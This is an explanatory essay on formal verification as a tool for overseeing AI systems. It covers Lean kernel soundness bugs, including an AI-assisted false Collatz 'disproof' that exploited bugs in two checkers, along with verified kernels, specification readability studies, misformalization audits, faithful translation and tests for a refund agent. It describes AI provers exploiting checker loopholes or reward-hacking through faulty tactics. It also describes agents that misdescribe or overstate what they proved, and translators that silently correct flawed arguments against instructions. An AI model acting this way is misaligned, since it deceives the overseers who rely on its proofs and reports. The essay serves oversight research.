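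A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to make every statement provable, because in Lean's logic, as in ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Lean has a statement called `False` that should have no proof. If a bug allows a proof of it, the same bug allows proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, its negation, and the claim that no refund ever exceeded its limit.

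Some failures happen before a proof reaches the kernel. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a search tactic could report success, without the usual warning, even though no theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this fault behind at least three proofs that DeepSeek had credited to its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems, and two were for problems in PutnamBench, which draws on a university competition. Checking which theorems the kernel had accepted would have exposed the error, but the people who counted the successes relied on a message from another part of the program.

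The best-known failure of the kernel itself came in July 2026 and concerned the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with the help of AI, that contained no gaps. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug, and the Lean developers had a fix within an hour. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to a missing check in the part of the kernel that handles certain complicated data types.

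The false disproof had also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda made the check that was missing from the official kernel, but the outdated version had an unrelated bug. The proof was built so that the step the official kernel failed to examine was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug worked even through comparator. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have caught the false proof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

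If two checkers each wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, at random and independently, both would accept only about one in a million. This estimate doesn't apply to a system that deliberately searches for a false proof both will accept. Such a system needs one usable bug in each checker and can then design a single proof that exploits both.

More bugs followed in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes several of them:

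| Kind of fault in the official kernel | What happened with other checkers |
|---|---|
| A faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | Nanoda also accepted the false proof |
| Stored answers that made a verdict depend on the order of earlier questions | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| Corruption of the computer's memory | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected |
| Errors in old versions of an outside library for arithmetic | Kernels that do not use the library catch the errors |

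The first row is the most worrying, because two kernels written by different people accepted the same false proof. The developers believed that a third kernel, lean4lean, did not have the fault. But lean4lean had shared the official kernel's fault in July, because its code for those data types was translated from the official kernel's. Adding a checker therefore helps less if its code is based on another checker's.

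Some kernel bugs are more useful to an attacker than others. In July, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find one that works only if hostile code runs in the same process as the kernel. Such code can already cheat in cruder ways, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that comparator was not affected. A bug is more serious if it still works when the proof is exported and checked elsewhere.

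People deliberately searched for most of these bugs, with help from AI systems. It is less clear whether an AI system would exploit one unasked. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, one party to a bet on the subject argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that companies have strong reasons to train models on theorem proving. Ammanamanchi and colleagues likewise expect provers trained with reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that increases their reward. However, Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not seen an agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless explicitly asked to.

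The DeepSeek proofs suggest how both could be right. If a model in training happens to use a faulty tactic and the training program counts the result as a success, the model becomes more likely to use that tactic again, even if it never looked for a bug. The same pressure made Wen and colleagues' models more convincing to human reviewers. A kernel is much harder to fool than a tired reviewer, but a model in training can be run against a program far more often than against a person.

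### Is a second checker worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who helped to create Isabelle, took the Collatz episode as evidence that using a second checker is the wrong approach. A second checker can only work if the first system stores the complete proof in a form it can export, which Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, considers a waste of memory. He compares the approach to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

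Paulson prefers a design that goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner. The programming language itself ensures that only the kernel's functions can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof afterwards. The kernel can then be very small. Isabelle and its relatives begin with a few axioms and construct data types and recursive functions from them, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. Lean builds more of this machinery into its kernel, and the July bug was in that machinery. Paulson also blames such machinery for several soundness bugs in Rocq. He does not claim that the design he prefers is immune, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

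de Moura published his account of the Collatz bug two days later. It does not mention Paulson, but it answers him on two points. The first is that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. De Moura adds that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had meanwhile used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of those. So Paulson's remark was out of date almost as soon as he made it. The August bug that nanoda missed is a point in his favour, but on the public record nanoda caught more of the kernel's faults than it missed. These catches all came from a deliberate hunt for bugs, though. They don't show that a second checker has ever saved someone who was relying on a false theorem.

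De Moura also rejects a suggestion to restrict the programs that users can run inside Lean so that nobody could express the July exploit, because an attacker could still write the stored files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input on its own, in a separate process, and that requires a stored proof to send to it. This argument seems decisive when an untrusted AI system writes the proof. The stored proof, which Paulson compares to a spare car, is not worth keeping for a mathematician who works alone and honestly, but someone overseeing an untrusted system has more reason to want one.

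Paulson's argument for small kernels still holds, because a smaller kernel has fewer places for bugs whether or not there is a second kernel. Lean's developers are moving partly towards his position by simplifying the logic that a kernel has to implement and writing simpler kernels.

An older remark by Paulson suggests that the dispute concerns a lesser source of error. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz, Kumar and colleagues, years before AI systems wrote proofs, he said that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Better kernels do not prevent these mistakes.

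### Proving the checker correct

Another response to bugs in a checker is to prove that the checker has none. In October, de Moura (*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026) announced that Lean comes with con-leche and con-ron, two proof-checking kernels verified in this way. Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

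The theorem about con-leche is that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of mathematical objects for which all the accepted statements are true. No objects make `False` true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. A missing check like the one behind the Collatz disproof would have made this theorem unprovable. The kernel checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

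The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent system of this strength from proving its own consistency. Confidence in the theorem also depends on the official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche and could in principle have let a mistake through because of a bug. Running other kernels over the same proof would reduce that risk. An AI wrote the proof, but this matters less than it might seem, because a proof can be checked without trusting its author. Somebody still has to read the theorem's statement and agree that it describes a trustworthy kernel.

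Third, the theorem describes con-leche as a program in Lean's language, but a computer runs the instructions that a compiler makes from it, with the help of supporting code called the runtime. The proof doesn't rule out bugs in the compiler or the runtime. In April 2026, *Who watches the watchers*, by kirancodes, reported one such bug, a memory fault in the runtime that affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

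Con-ron addresses this third assumption. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. Con-ron therefore depends on a different compiler and runtime, which are unlikely to have the same bug. A proof that passes both kernels is much more trustworthy than the Collatz disproof was in July, when each checker had an ordinary programming mistake.

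A user can now run all the kernels that come with Lean with a single command, but one project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the present way of using external kernels will not work at that scale. If AI systems write proofs faster than independent kernels can check them, overseers will be tempted to go back to the single official check.

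### Manipulating the verdict

A proof checker is much harder to manipulate than a reader of prose. Fluent writing, false confidence and length have no effect on it, and these are a large part of what an AI system can use to manipulate a person. Nobody has measured Lean's false acceptance rate as Wen and colleagues did for human reviewers. A single average would be misleading, because the rate appears to be very close to zero for ordinary proofs but is 100% when an AI system can exploit an unpatched bug in Lean. Such a system could get a false proof of any theorem accepted until someone discovered the bug.

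A false proof still leaves a complete record. Once the developers had fixed the July bug, anyone could rerun the Collatz disproof and see it fail. An organisation that keeps its AI system's proofs can recheck all of them overnight after every update, without further human review. It can't do the same with the judgement of a manager who approved a refund in March because the agent's explanation sounded reasonable. Rechecking does depend on someone installing the updates, and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted the Collatz disproof.

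An AI system that can't fool the kernel can still mislead the overseer. It could prove something true but beside the point, such as that each refund is within the amount paid, and let the overseer assume that this is sufficient. It could also misdescribe what it has proved. Six kernels accepted all 26 files on Artificial Wasteland, yet thirteen statements on the site's pages overstated what the files proved.

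The proof checker's verdict often reaches people as prose. A manager who reads "checked in Lean" in an agent's report has only the agent's word for it, and a screenshot of a passing check is hardly better. To get the protection described here, the manager, or someone the manager trusts, has to supply the statement to be proved and run the check on a computer the agent does not control.

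## Formal specifications

The statement that the manager gives to a proof checker is a formal specification. An engineer can also read a specification instead of the program it describes, and software can check an agent's payments against one as they happen. In each case the overseer relies on the specification meaning what somebody intended, and usually on somebody being able to read it.

### The refund rule in symbols

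Each reading of the shop's refund rule has its own formula, written here to cover every order:

- the limit on each payment: ∀*o* ∀*i*: *r*(*o*, *i*) ≤ *P*(*o*)
- the limit on the total: ∀*o*: Σᵢ *r*(*o*, *i*) ≤ *P*(*o*)

*r*(*o*, *i*) is the amount of the *i*th refund on order *o*, and *P*(*o*) is the amount the customer paid for that order. ∀ means "for every", ≤ means "is at most", and Σᵢ means "add up over every *i*". On the $100 order with two refunds of $60, the first formula holds and the second fails.

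The main attraction of formal notation is that a reader who knows the symbols can't mistake one limit for the other. But the letters still refer to things in the shop, and neither formula specifies whether *r* includes store credit or whether *P* includes the delivery charge. Somebody has to decide both before anyone can apply the rule.

Rules about behaviour over time are often written in temporal logic, which adds symbols such as G for "at every moment from now on" and F for "now or at some later moment". If *T* is the running total of refunds on an order, the limit on the total becomes G(*T* ≤ *P*). A rule that the shop must eventually pay every refund it approves is G(approved → F paid), where → means "if … then".

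### Can people read specifications?

Researchers who work on autonomous systems often describe such formulas as interpretable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Participants saw a grid on which a blue team had to fetch a flag and carry it home while avoiding stationary red agents. They also saw a specification for blue's movements in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that change over time. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. They could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could meet it, or invalid because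 some plan that met it would let blue lose. Each person judged 30 cases and earned extra money for every correct answer.

The specifications came in three formats. Some participants' cases showed the raw formula, others showed indented English text with words in place of the symbols, and others showed a decision tree. Everyone first practised on all three formats and received feedback.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. That strategy would never catch a bad specification, so the participants' lower score doesn't show that they got nothing from the formulas. But they too leaned towards "valid". They got most cases right when the specification was valid, but most wrong when it allowed blue to lose.

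This bias matters more to an overseer than the average score, because it leads to false acceptances. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A manager reading the limit on each payment could do the same. The manager might try a refund of $60 on a $100 order, which the formula allows, then one of $120, which it forbids, and approve the rule without thinking of two refunds on the same order.

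The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore not the main obstacle. A reader given a prose translation still has the hard task of considering every plan the specification permits. Accuracy also did not fall significantly as the formulas got longer, but the longest had only 49 symbols, far fewer than most real systems would need.

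People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Participants were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A manager may therefore learn very little by asking an engineer whether they are sure.

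Siu and colleagues don't treat the 45% as an estimate for working engineers. The task was new to everyone, most participants had little relevant training, and a real mistake would have worse consequences than a lost bonus. But the review of earlier experiments by Siu and colleagues suggests that training leaves much of the problem in place. Vinter and colleagues had tested computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language based on set theory. The scientists often fell back on habits from ordinary language, such as treating a case as relevant because it used the same words as the rule. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In a study of students on a specification course, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer found that accuracy fell as the questions moved from vocabulary to meaning, from 89% for recognising Z's symbols to 79% for logical implications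 and 63% for incomplete operations.

Greenman and colleagues studied students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, the kind with G and F. Participants made many errors when translating English into formulas, but usually did well when translating formulas into English. They also judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula, and scored higher than the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment. Part of the gap may come from having two possible answers instead of three. The question was also easier, because it concerned one sequence rather than every sequence that a rule allows. Siu and colleagues still found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed the data. In one round, correct answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones when the sequence broke the formula.

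Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch for *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*. The engineers found formal notation hard to understand and inconsistencies between specifications hard to identify, though most thought formal verification could make systems safer. Thirteen engineers with a background in formal methods then compared two presentations of a failed check. One was the raw output of a model checker, a program that searches a model of a system for behaviour that violates a formula and returns an example, called a counterexample. The other highlighted the faulty states and variables and added a statement naming the component and requirement involved. Most of the 13 found the explained version quicker and easier to understand.

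A simple counterexample to the refund rule is a $100 order with two $60 refunds. A manager can judge it without knowing what Σ means. However, the Bosch study recorded opinions rather than accuracy, and a generated explanation brings prose back into the interface.

Opinions are a weak measure here because people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated AI-written specifications highly for clarity and accuracy. They may have been right, but the study didn't test whether they could spot an incorrect specification. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. In one of its two studies, 86 people judged postconditions, which are formal conditions on a program's output. The researchers varied whether the postcondition was correct,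 whether it came with a comment in ordinary language, and how good the comment was. They limited the number of cases to ten because pilot participants began to lose attention after that. An AI system that writes a formula usually writes the comment too, so it could use the comment to steer a reader who finds the formula difficult.

### Statements that miss their meaning

Misformalization is a problem even for a perfect reader if the reader never compares the formula with its author's intention. Buzzard's Xena Project post has an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

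∀ *a* *b* *c* *n* : ℕ, *n* ≥ 3 → *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) include 0. If *a*, *b* and *c* are 0 and *n* is 3, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. The correct version requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because no valid proof exists. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an engineer expresses the limit on the total as "the amount left on an order is never below zero", or *P* − *T* ≥ 0, and uses natural numbers. Natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 100 − 120 as 0. The order with $120 of refunds then meets the rule, as does every other order. An AI system could prove in one line that the shop's software obeys this rule, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

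Lean has several conventions of this kind, including that 2/0 is 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to look for such hazards in the five collections of problems they audited and in copies and adaptations of them. The programs checked about 10,000 problems and produced 4,833 findings. Many findings only warn that a subtraction or division might give an unintended result, and one fault can recur in several copies, so the total does not mean that about half the problems are faulty. In 398 cases the programs certified a definite fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a set of contradictory assumptions.

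*Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives a better idea of where mistakes come from. It describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, many of them unsolved problems. Contributors had found and repaired 291 misformalizations:

| Source of the mistake | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The formal version departs from a clear text | 140 (48%) | The formalizer left out a condition |
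| The formalizer overlooked how Lean defines something | 103 (35%) | A rule required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including the zeros above its highest power |
| The text omits something that experts take for granted | 23 (8%) | A question concerned only sufficiently large numbers |
| The text changed as people repeated it | 15 (5%) | "At most" a certain infinite number became "equal to" it |
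| The formalizer misjudged Lean's grammar | 9 (3%) | A bracket was in the wrong place |
| The source itself was mistaken | 1 (under 1%) | One of Paul Erdős's problems did not read as intended |

More than four-fifths of the mistakes occurred even though the original text was clear. The shop's ambiguous rule is similar to the 23 cases in which the text lacked detail. Business policies would probably produce a larger share of such cases, because the people who write them are rarely as careful as mathematicians.

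The 291 repairs don't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many mistakes remain. An audit of 100 statements from the same collection gives a better idea of the rate. It found at least 14 unfaithful statements that human reviewers had approved. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were no easier to prove, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only those last three could lead someone to accept a proof that establishes less than it should.

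Formal statements about programs have a similar error rate. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI models write Lean specifications for 3,037 programming exercises and kept only those that passed test cases and review by other models. Experts then reviewed 300 of the problems and found errors in 21, and an attempt to prove the accompanying programs correct exposed one more. The error rate was therefore about 7%, even though the exercises were short and clearly described and the specifications had passed two rounds of automatic checks.

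Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the claim a reader has in mind. Buzzard estimates that around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "Lean code available" beside the title might easily assume it did.

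### Translators that correct mistakes

An AI system that translates an argument into Lean usually keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. If the argument contains a mistake, the easiest way to get the translation accepted may be to correct the mistake without mentioning it.

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) measured how often a system mistranslated students' proofs in a university linear algebra course. Students wrote proofs in ordinary language, and the system translated each step into Lean, checked it and reported back in ordinary language. Experts judged that the system had mistranslated 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of the 117 wrong ones (about 19%). In 12 cases the cause was a student's small slip, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean could not process the step as written, so the translator corrected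 it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

The translation error rate averaged over all steps would be about 3%. That figure would be badly misleading because the translator was least reliable on the incorrect steps, which are the ones an overseer most needs to find.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. A user gave a GPT-6 model a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is at least 0 whenever *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). At *x* = 0, the wrong version gives −1 and the right one gives 1. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean's check confirmed that the theorem was true, but the user's argument was still wrong.

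Their criticism of a much larger proof centres on the same distinction. In 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time when a suitable force acts on the fluid. The company released a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a Lean formalization. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two diverge in places.

One estimate in the paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation in terms of the source, the function on the other side of the equation. To control *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper needs *m* + 4 derivatives of the source. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. The Lean proof uses the extra derivative to get an infinite sum whose terms shrink like 1/|*k*|⁴, while the paper's argument ends with one whose terms shrink like 1/|*k*|³. The paper and the Lean proof also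 differ on a second estimate, which concerns the effect of pressure, in both what they bound and how they prove it. The Lean version includes an extra quantity that the paper's version avoids.

The theorem holds despite these differences. OpenAI's Lean proof ends in the formal statement from *Formal Conjectures*, changed only in matters such as imports and notation. People other than the proof's authors had already written and published that statement, which corresponds to two of the four outcomes in the official description of the Navier–Stokes prize problem. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code establishes the theorem. The Lean proof doesn't use the paper's sharper estimates, so the theorem evidently doesn't need them.

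Lean has not checked the paper's own reasoning. The paper's estimate with *m* + 4 derivatives may well be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is wrong, but the Lean code doesn't help a reader who doubts it. As with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, this matters only to people who want the argument as well as the result. They still need either a mathematician to read the paper or a formal version that follows it step by step.

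### Can a machine always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a more general claim, that no computer program can translate all mathematical prose faithfully. Their argument uses a textbook author who writes a computer program that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one of them, *p*, and defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which the equation

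*p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

1. The remark is true of every number, so it is true of *r* if *r* exists.
2. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no smallest *n* without one. Then *N* and *r* don't exist, and the remark is about nothing.
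3. In that case, any translation that Lean accepts must be about something else. A faithful translator would have to refuse.
4. To know when to refuse, the translator must decide, for any polynomial on the list, whether some *n* leaves the equation without a solution. No algorithm can do this.

The last step builds on the answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. The translator's question is harder because it concerns infinitely many equations at once. With nine or more unknowns *x*, even a machine that could always determine whether a computer program will eventually stop could not answer it. Bastounis and colleagues extend the result to problems arbitrarily high in the standard ranking of undecidable questions.

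Trial and error doesn't solve this. For example, *p* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0 for every *n*, so *N* doesn't exist. Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A translator that uses this function gives *N* the value 0, even though the author failed to define it. Then *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the result because (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

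The argument seems correct, but its practical importance is limited. It rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, much as the undecidability of the halting problem rules out a program that can tell whether any given program halts, yet people still verify particular programs. A translator could also make the hidden assumption explicit and leave a gap labelled "prove that *N* exists". The author would then have to fill the gap, which might be impossible, but nobody would be misled. The result also gives no estimate of how often translators fail on texts that people write.

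The refund rule raises a different problem, which is what the shop meant by "refund." The quantities exist, since a finite list of payments always has a total. No amount of computing can determine the shop's meaning, but the manager can explain it in one sentence.

### How much is left to read

If software checks the proof, people have only the statement to check. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, considers this a way to oversee AI systems whose arguments are too long for anyone to follow: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a long proof. He concedes that checking a translation between natural and formal language isn't trivial, and that a person has to understand the definitions and assumptions as well as the statement. Still, he expects the material a person must check to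 be much smaller than the proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually easy case, because its statement needs only whole numbers, powers and addition. Buzzard describes two harder ones. When he wrote, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that the theorem's meaning depends on. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern.

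So Miranda is right that formal methods shrink what people must read, here to about 2% of the imported code. But what remains can still be too much for people to check. Reading 5,600 lines at ten seconds each would take almost 16 hours, and the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did badly with formulas of a few dozen symbols.

Buzzard considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the classification theorem is correctly stated. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. The proof does provide some evidence, because if a faulty definition dropped a group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a definition loose enough to admit extra groups to the list would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the error. Rewarding an AI system for finished proofs while letting it write its own definitions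 would encourage loose definitions.

Miranda also believes that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* is much more pessimistic, based on the company's experience of specifying real systems for clients. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and a few other kinds of software have natural specifications, which are mathematically clean, stable, and acceptable to both designers and users, but most systems don't. Clients offer two slides or 7,000 pages of loosely structured prose, and when Galois points out that the system departs from these documents, the client may reply that it doesn't matter.

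PDF has proved hard to specify formally, even though it has an official standard and many programs that read it. Those programs all try to repair faulty files, and each does it differently. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could classify some files as clearly good and some as clearly bad, but not the majority. After several years, its formal specification still didn't match how existing programs behave or settle how they should behave.

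Both views fit parts of the refund agent's work. The limit on the total is clean, stable and easy to agree on. A requirement to treat customers fairly is none of these, and a formula for it would probably be somebody's guess. Galois also says that writing a specification, even without proving anything, tends to uncover most of a system's bugs because it forces people to answer questions they had never considered. For example, an engineer who tries to write the shop's rule as an inequality has to ask at once whether to include Σ.

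### Finding wrong statements

Four kinds of check can catch a misformalization, and each misses some mistakes that another would find.

The easiest check is a test lemma, a small fact that should follow from a definition if the definition is right. *Formal Conjectures* asks contributors to supply them, and test lemmas and other basic facts about definitions make up 36% of its statements. For the refund rule, an engineer could ask Lean to prove that refunds of $60 and $40 on a $100 order are allowed, and that two refunds of $60 are not. The faulty rule with natural-number subtraction fails the second test. So does a rule that stores an order's refunds as a set of amounts, another plausible mistake. A set ignores repetition, so {60, 60} is the same as {60}, and the total comes to $60. Whether test lemmas catch a mistake depends on the cases chosen. A test with refunds of $70 and $50 would have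 missed this one, because a set keeps two different amounts.

Trying to disprove a statement takes less foresight. Google DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof system on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and people inspect the results. An unexpected disproof usually means the statement was wrong, as it would for Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. A suspiciously easy proof of a famous problem suggests the same. The refund rule can't be disproved, because a policy is neither true nor false, but a prover could try to show that no order can break it. If the prover succeeds, as it would with the natural-number version, the rule forbids nothing.

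A third check is to write the requirement twice and prove that the two versions are equivalent. Wang and colleagues paired each specification with a version that can be run on test cases. Their attempts to prove the pairs equivalent exposed errors in 31 of the 3,037 problems, all of which had passed the tests and the AI judges. But the proof still succeeds if both versions contain the same misunderstanding. Human reviewers found nine such cases among the 300 problems they examined. A model that interprets "refund" as a single payment would probably do so in both versions, and the proof would then make the error look more trustworthy. The check is more useful if different people, or at least unrelated models, write the two versions without seeing each other's work.

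Expert review can catch a shared misunderstanding, because the expert compares the formula with the original text. But few people know both the notation and the subject, as this review requires. Experts also miss errors, as shown by the audit that found at least 14 unfaithful statements in 100.

AI models can do some of this reviewing, but their record is mixed. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, report that a leading translation model had a published accuracy of 97%, as judged by other models, but 67% when a Lean expert examined its output. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who disputed this. One of them looked at a book for which Meta claimed 56% of the target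 statements and could not find any that were accurate.

Newer methods do better. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) accepts a translation only if it compiles in Lean and two models from different families judge it faithful. This verdict matched that of most human reviewers in 91.5% of cases, and most of its errors were rejections of faithful translations, which are safer than acceptances of unfaithful ones. The paper also confirms that Lean's feedback is a poor guide to meaning. When a translating agent could see Lean's error messages, many more of its translations compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the faithfulness test.

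LeanSide translates each step of a student's proof into Lean, then back into ordinary language for the student to review. The model that translates it back is given the Lean code but not the student's proof, so it can't repeat the student's words. Measured against experts' judgement, students who could not write Lean recognised 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. The second figure is uncertain because there were only 40 unfaithful steps, but it shows no sign of the strong bias towards acceptance in the capture-the-flag experiment. The students had the advantages of judging one short claim at a time and knowing what they had meant.

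A manager has the same knowledge about the shop's policy. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people examples of what a specification allows and having them choose among several specifications instead of approving one. An engineer could show the manager the two $60 refunds, explain that one version of the rule permits them and the other forbids them, and ask which version the shop wants. The answer would settle the Σ without the manager having to read it, and the engineer could add the case to the test lemmas.

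When the statement was written also matters. The Navier–Stokes statement was public before OpenAI's proof, so nobody could have adjusted its wording to suit that proof. Formal proofs of two other recent results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, also used statements that were already in the collection. A shop can take the same precaution by settling its formula and test cases before asking an agent to prove that its payments comply.

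## Executable tests

An engineer can turn the manager's answer about two $60 refunds on a $100 order into a test by running the shop's software on that order and comparing the results. This doesn't require anyone to state the whole rule in a formal language or trust a description of the software, but someone still has to choose the cases and decide the right answers.

### From a rule to a verdict

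A test consists of a concrete input, an expected output and a comparison that returns a verdict. In the programming language Python, a test of the refund rule could look like this:

```
def test_second_refund():
    order = Order(paid=100)
    assert order.refund(60) == "paid"
    assert order.refund(60) == "refused"
```

The second line creates a $100 order. Each `assert` line requests a $60 refund and compares the software's response with the expected one, and the test fails if either response differs. The shop's policy left open whether the refund limit applied to each payment or to their total, and the word "refused" specifies the total. An engineer who thought the limit applied to each payment would write "paid" there, and the test would then pass when the software overpaid.

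A test's expected answer comes from what programmers call an oracle, which can be a written requirement, a second program or a reviewer's judgement. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that running more tests samples more of a program's behaviour but doesn't check whether the expected answers are correct.

One test rules out some faulty programs and misses others. Here is how three possible refund programs would treat the same requests:

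| Requests on a $100 order | Limit on each payment | One refund per order | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| $60, then $60 | Pays both | Refuses the second | Refuses the second |
| $60, then $40 | Pays both | Refuses the second | Pays both |

All three programs pass a test with a single $60 refund. A second request for $60 exposes the program that checks each payment separately, but exposing the one that refuses too much requires a second request for $40.

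Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Coverage would not help here. The program that checks each payment pays a refund if it is at most the price and otherwise refuses it. A test with $60 and a test with $120 run every line, and both tests pass. The program's fault is that it lacks code to record earlier refunds, which coverage can't reveal because it measures only existing lines.

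Mutation testing is more demanding. An engineer damages a correct program on purpose, for instance so that it no longer counts earlier refunds, and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, the engineer knows a test is missing.

### Random inputs and simulated customers

Example tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A property-based test generates random inputs and checks a general rule, such as that total refunds on an order never exceed its price. Suppose each test order costs $100 and gets two refund requests, each equally likely to be any amount up to $100. A program that checks each request separately will pay both, and the total will exceed $100 half the time. A test of ten such orders would miss the fault about once in 1,000 runs. If the generator adds a second request to only one order in a hundred, the same test would miss it 95% of the time.

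A program that refuses every refund would never exceed the limit, so the test also needs a second rule, such as requiring the program to pay any request that fits within the amount left.

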